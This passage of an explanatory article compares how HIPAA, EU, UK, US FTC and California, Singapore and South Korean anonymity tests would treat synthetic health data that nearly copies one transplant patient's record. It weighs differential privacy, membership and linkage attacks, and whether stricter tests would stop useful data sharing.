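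To show a breach, Mustaquim and colleagues would need a generator with a stated ε and a set of people left out of its training. If ε were 1, an attack that reliably identified more than 0.27% of training-set members at a 0.1% false-positive rate would be enough. Their experiment can't rule out a breach, but it provides no evidence of one.

### Could an expert rely on ε?

Under HIPAA, an expert has to find that the risk of identification is very small. The differential privacy parameter ε limits how much a patient's record can add to the risk that exists without it, but ε isn't itself a probability of identification. If a transplant patient can already be identified from his sister's chart, an ε of 0.1 for his own record won't remove that risk. The expert would still have to estimate that background risk and show that it stays very small after the increase ε allows.

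In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024), Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii argue that applying differential privacy well requires answering some of the same messy questions it was supposed to avoid, such as what the unit of privacy should be. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), experts named nine kinds of information that should accompany a guarantee, including ε, δ, the unit of privacy and the algorithm's settings, so a certificate that gives only ε omits most of what the HIPAA expert needs.

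Near and Darais say that an ε of 1 or less is a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. With a small ε, an expert could reasonably conclude that the generator adds very little to anyone's risk, provided that the unit is the whole patient, the accounting includes tuning, and a tested library did the training. That conclusion would hold whether the AI company or the public receives the data, and it would cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. It would also rest on published principles and NIST guidelines, which should help meet HIPAA's requirement that the methods be generally accepted.

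An expert couldn't reach the same conclusion from ε = 8 alone, because that limit permits an almost perfect attack. The generator might still be safe enough to approve for a particular recipient, but the reason would be that good attacks had failed on the most unusual patients, and the expert's report should say so.

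## Do other regulators' anonymity tests do better?

Neither HIPAA test mentions trained models, so experts who want to examine a generator have to work out their own method. European regulators have addressed models directly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no list of identifiers to delete. It treats data as anonymous, and so outside its scope, if nobody could identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The GDPR wouldn't normally apply to an American hospital's file, but the near-copy of the transplant patient's record is still useful for comparing the tests.

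### When is a model anonymous?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test for when an AI model is anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model. The other is that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident.

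Under this approach, both the file and the hospital's generator would have to pass. A regulator could ask what happens when a customer requests only heart transplant patients, or when someone downloads the generator's parameters. The AI company's model would need its own assessment because it may have kept personal data from the file or elsewhere.

The Opinion is much less clear about how to measure these risks. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that it tells assessors to consider direct access to the model and to use state-of-the-art attacks. But it doesn't specify which attacks to use or how much the attacker already knows. It also sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a developer who tries a few weak attacks could wrongly conclude in good faith that the risk is insignificant, as a HIPAA expert could.

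### Anonymous for whom?

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names.

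The Court held that coded data are personal data for an organisation holding them only if it could realistically identify the people they describe. The SRB still had to tell the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected the data.

This resembles HIPAA's idea of an anticipated recipient, but European law also covers later recipients. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which takes account of the ruling, says that if a company is reasonably likely to pass data to somebody who may be able to identify the people in them, the data are personal for that transfer and for the final recipient, and indirectly for the company.

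Suppose the hospital sells its synthetic file to an AI company whose staff have never heard of the transplant patient. If the company's public chatbot could repeat the near-copy, the people who saw his fundraising page are relevant to whether the file is anonymous. A HIPAA expert may leave them out, because the American rule doesn't mention later recipients. The draft doesn't discuss chatbots that repeat synthetic rows, but its reasoning about onward transfers fits them well.

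### What the 2026 draft asks

The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 to replace guidance from 2014. The draft defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in some context, so that somebody could treat them differently. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them there, even without a name.

Under the draft, data are anonymous if they meet three criteria. Data that fail any of them need further analysis, because a failure doesn't always make somebody identifiable.

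*No Record Isolation* means the data contain no unique combination of details relating to a single person. The EDPB says assessors can generally check this using the data alone. This check works for an edited table but poorly for synthetic data. In a synthetic table with 100 columns, almost every row is unique, including rows that describe no real person. Like k-anonymity, the check can also miss the transplant patient if the file contains several versions of his record.

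*No Linkage* requires that nobody can link a record to one in another dataset that relates, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person (as worded by Inside Privacy, 2026, a blog by the law firm Covington). The near-copy fails if a reader can match it to the fundraising page. The generator's change to his blood pressure doesn't help much. The EDPB warns that it is typically hard to tell whether errors in the data are large enough to prevent a match.

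The draft also describes health data that could pass this criterion, such as physiological measurements that vary over time and are similar for many patients. The intensive care readings that resisted membership attacks fit this description, but a heart transplant doesn't, because it remains part of the patient's history for life and his friends have written about it online.

*No Inference* means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, depend on the data, and go beyond what general knowledge would show. In the EDPB's example of a harmless inference, somebody told that green is a popular colour may conclude that Connor likes green, but the statement contains nothing about Connor in particular. The guess about a Vermonter's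 car is harmless for the same reason.

The draft explicitly applies this criterion to synthetic data and AI models, because someone could query them with known facts about a person to learn new ones. It also covers membership inference, giving the example of a rowing club's data revealing that Alex is a member. It is debatable whether HIPAA requires an expert to consider that risk.

### Testing with and without the patient

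The EDPB describes three ways to find out whether an inference depends on a person's record. Ideally, the assessor traces how the inference was made. If the system is too opaque for that, the assessor can produce the data twice, once with the person's record and once without, and check whether the inference works equally well both times. If neither is possible, the assessor can try to show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

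The second method suits generators well. If a generator trained without the transplant patient's record never produces his combination of details, but one trained with it does, his record caused the output. Differential privacy uses the same comparison.

Repeating the comparison for every patient would take a lot of computation, but a hospital could reduce the work by using general knowledge to clear the easy cases. High blood pressure is common at 60, for example, so the hospital doesn't need to retrain a model to explain why a synthetic 60-year-old has it. It could then run the comparison only for patients whose details general knowledge can't explain, if it can find them.

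### One exposed patient is enough

The draft's strictest requirement is that the likelihood of identification be insignificant for every person in a dataset, not just on average. An attack can succeed by identifying just one person, so the hospital couldn't offset the transplant patient's exposure against the safety of the 9,999 others.

*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, gives a more relaxed reading of the draft, in which a few personal records don't automatically make the whole dataset personal. The draft supports this only if the organisation handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. A hospital that sells everything in one file would have to treat the whole file as containing personal data.

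The draft does require the attacker to have some confidence in the result. In one example, somebody infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right with significant confidence, and can't tell which one except by guessing. The draft doesn't count this as a successful attack. The Safe Harbor records in the federal test might pass on the same grounds, since 18 of the 20 apparent matches were wrong. The near-copy wouldn't, because somebody who finds the fundraising page has good reason to think the match is right.

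### Which attackers count?

The draft lists people and organisations an assessor might need to consider, including rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, unethical companies, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Not all of them will be relevant every time, but the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

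Assessors may generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. But the draft says contractual promises should only supplement technical protections, because the parties can change or ignore their promises. It also says AI agents will probably make attacks easier, partly by gathering scattered public information. The expert therefore can't dismiss the fundraising page just because finding it used to take a person several hours.

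An organisation can apply the three criteria in two ways. The simplified approach ignores differences between attackers, so a weakness counts against the data no matter who could exploit it. In the contextual approach, the assessor considers what each relevant person or organisation could realistically do. This follows the legal standard more closely, but according to the draft, it can wrongly clear data when the assessor doesn't know what someone is capable of.

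One of the draft's examples shows how much this choice matters. A research institute holds data in which someone could identify a patient if they knew the patient's sex, year of birth and rough postcode, and knew that the patient was in the data. The institute has strong security and concludes that friends and relatives are extremely unlikely to obtain the file, even after a leak. A hospital could use similar reasoning to approve a file containing the near-copy for a locked-down laboratory, but not easily for an AI company that will use the file to train a public model.

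### How long does a finding last?

Under the draft, anonymous data become personal data again if identification later becomes more likely, and whoever controls their use is accountable for what happens next. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment and safety margins. HHS, by contrast, says that data already released do not become identifiable when an expert's time-limited determination expires.

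The European approach makes more sense as attacks improve, but it can leave a company with obligations that aren't easy to meet, especially if the company has already published a model trained on the file.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October, according to the guidelines' web page. Based on earlier guidelines, Sidley expects the final version to keep most of the text.

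The law behind the draft may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. EU privacy regulators objected that this would narrow the definition significantly. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes). The European Parliament still had to settle its position before final negotiations could begin, so the present definition remains in force.

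### The motivated intruder

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects anonymisation to make the risk of identification "sufficiently remote". An organisation checks this by considering whether a motivated intruder, a competent person with appropriate resources, could identify somebody in the data. In the ICO's traditional description, the intruder can search the web, use libraries and public records, and make enquiries, but isn't assumed to have specialist hacking skills or to commit crimes.

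This test is easy to understand, and an organisation can run it by asking someone to try to identify people from the data. Because the intruder is motivated by definition, a hospital can't argue that nobody would bother. The test also fits the transplant patient's case unusually well, since the intruder needs only a search engine to find his fundraising page.

The result depends heavily on where the intruder starts. Suppose the file has 100,000 rows, ten of which are versions of the transplant patient. An intruder who investigates 500 random rows has about a 5% chance of picking any of the ten. An intruder who starts with online appeals and news stories about local patients, then searches the file for each patient, would probably find him quickly. Sweeney worked this way when she matched newspaper stories to hospital records in Washington State.

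It is less clear whether the intruder would run a membership attack that involves training 1,000 generators. Ganev and De Cristofaro say the test can cover attackers of varying ability. That is reasonable for data on the open web, but some of those attackers would be far more capable than the persistent amateur the test traditionally assumes. AI agents that can write and run the attack may make this difference in ability less important.

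### From legal risks to attacks

European guidance from 2014 and the ICO both name three risks that anonymisation must reduce: singling people out, linking records, and inferring facts. Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk to an attack that researchers can run on a generator, which gives assessors a more definite test than a legal definition does.

They test singling out with *differencing attacks*. The attacker queries the generator repeatedly and looks for unusually specific or recurring outputs. After finding a likely target, the attacker compares the generator's behaviour, or its privacy scores, with and without that person's record. Linkability corresponds to membership inference, because a successful attack links a known record to the training data. Inference corresponds to attribute inference, but only to the extent that including the person's record improves the guess. An attack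 that reconstructs whole records counts as evidence of all three risks.

Ganev and De Cristofaro admit that the mapping is incomplete, and two of the gaps they mention apply to the transplant patient. A synthetic dataset can resist differencing attacks and still contain a row with somebody's unique combination of details. Membership inference doesn't test whether somebody could match a synthetic row directly to an outside database or a fundraising page. An assessor who ran only the listed attacks could therefore miss the simplest way to identify him. Their table names specific attacks for the other categories but none for differencing, so the assessor would have to design one.

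The mapping doesn't quite fit the EDPB's new draft either. Ganev and De Cristofaro place membership inference under linkability, while the draft places it under inference. This matters little to a hospital that runs every attack, but one that reports only one result per criterion could leave out an attack's result.

They set no universal pass mark for the attacks, because the law depends on context. They conclude that synthetic data alone don't anonymise sufficiently, but that differential privacy can in suitable circumstances. Experiments on memorisation show that a generator can reproduce original observations. This contradicts the more optimistic argument from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that creating synthetic data makes attacks "virtually impossible" because the original observations are no longer there.

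### Guidance from Singapore and South Korea

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published a proposed guide to synthetic data in 2024. The guide sets out five steps: understanding the source data, preparing it, generating the synthetic data, assessing the risk of re-identification, and managing the remaining risk. In a guide published the same year, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also asks organisations to check the safety of synthetic data, as well as its usefulness, before using it.

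Both regulators therefore treat synthetic data as something to test, whereas OCR has issued no guidance on it. Singapore's preparation step could help protect the transplant patient, because a hospital can remove his record or make it vaguer before training the generator. But neither a sequence of steps nor a general instruction to check safety guarantees that anyone will notice his record. If the hospital assesses the risk with an average similarity score, it could complete every step and still release the near-copy.

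### American rules outside HIPAA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set three conditions for de-identified data in a 2012 privacy report. A company must take reasonable steps to de-identify the data, publicly promise not to re-identify them, and bar recipients by contract from re-identifying them. The FTC can take action against a company that breaks its public promise.

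These conditions fill a gap in HIPAA, which lets an AI company receive a Safe Harbor file without promising anything. But they mostly control what people do with the data. The requirement to take reasonable steps might oblige a company to test a generator, since researchers have known for years that generators memorise training data, but the 2012 report doesn't describe such a test. A promise not to re-identify anyone also does little to stop a chatbot user from recognising the transplant patient by chance.

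An American regulator can, however, order a company to delete a trained model. In 2021 the FTC ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. That case concerned deception about how the company used and kept the photos, so it doesn't establish that a model contains personal data.

California's consumer privacy law has a more specific rule for patient data. It exempts patient information that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, but restricts what buyers can do with it. If either party lives or does business in California, a contract to sell or license such data must state that the data include de-identified patient information and that re-identification is illegal. The buyer may pass the data on only to people bound by restrictions at least as strict. The law allows an organisation to hire somebody to attempt re-identification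 as a test if the contract bans other uses of the results.

A company that bought the hospital's file could have trouble meeting the condition on passing data to others. If its chatbot repeats the near-copy, someone who never signed the contract has received a row from the file. The hospital could argue that this breaches the agreement, though a court might not treat a chatbot's answer as a transfer of data. Either way, the rule would apply only after the hospital had released the near-copy. California borrows HIPAA's test, so it would have missed him from the start for the same reasons.

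Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act could improve HIPAA's test, depending on the new standards HHS would write. Tightening the list of identifiers would do little about memorisation, but requiring hospitals to test generators could help a great deal. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Would stricter tests stop useful sharing?

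Almost every detailed health record is unique, so a strict test could make anonymous medical data nearly impossible to produce. In the newsletter article *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata welcomes the EDPB's attention to context but finds the framework too burdensome to simplify much in practice. Its follow-up, *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026), argues that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under messier and less transparent arrangements. Patients could then be worse off than under a test that accepts a small risk.

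The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 EU countries, urged lawmakers not to drop the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data. They regarded the change as one of the main simplifications in the package.

Failing an anonymity test doesn't make sharing illegal. The hospital could still share the data as personal data if it had a legal basis and suitable safeguards, much as HIPAA allows a limited data set for research. This works well for a university under contract but badly for a public AI model, whose developer would have to handle patients' rights over data it can't easily find or delete. The extra burden is at least justified there, because the near-copy is most dangerous in a public model.

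European regulators have also shown some flexibility. In May 2026, EDPB chair Anu Talus wrote to the Commission about plans to make Google share search data with competitors. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, even for click data that it called highly unique. Talus (2026) cautioned that the comments applied only to that case and that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. The letter weakens the claim that European regulators will never accept detailed data as anonymous, but it makes their decisions harder to predict.

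A hospital might be able to protect its most exposed patients without making the whole file useless. Removing 200 of its 10,000 patients before training would take out only 2% of its records. But those 200 could include nearly everyone with a rare disease, and protecting them would conflict with studying their illness whichever legal test applied.

A lenient test can also be costly, because a company that relies on it may be fined after sharing the data. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data that were supposed to be anonymous but weren't.

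### Which test would have caught the near-copy?

The near-copy would almost certainly have passed Safe Harbor, and whether it passed Expert Determination would have depended on where the expert looked. The table compares the other tests, assuming the hospital sells the file to train a public model and someone applies each test competently.

| Test | What it examines | Whose abilities count | How long a pass lasts | Would it catch the near-copy? |
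|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | The trained model | Anyone reasonably likely to get the model or query it | Until identification becomes likely | Yes, if testers request patients like him |
| EDPB draft Guidelines 02/2026 | Files and models | Anyone reasonably likely to get the data, directly or indirectly | Until identification becomes likely | Yes, under No Linkage and probably No Inference |
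| UK motivated intruder | Files and models | A competent, motivated person with suitable resources | Until a reassessment changes the result | Probably, if the intruder starts from public stories |
| FTC conditions | Mainly the data and the company's promises | No particular attacker | No fixed period | Only if "reasonable steps" include a search for him |
| California's patient data rule | Data that met HIPAA's standard | Same as HIPAA, with limits on buyers | No fixed period | No, except where a HIPAA expert would |

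The EDPB's draft is the most likely to identify the risk to this patient. A hospital using it would have to consider the fundraising page, the people who might eventually query the chatbot, and the possibility that one patient is exposed while everyone else is safe. If the hospital kept the generator online, it would also need Opinion 28/2024, because a near-copy missing from one file could appear in the next.

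The motivated intruder test might find him with far less work. A hospital could give somebody the synthetic file and a week to look for patients who have appeared in the news or raised money online. That wouldn't measure subtle leaks or show that the generator is safe, but it could catch a near-copy like his. An American hospital could already do this under Expert Determination, without any rule change from HHS.
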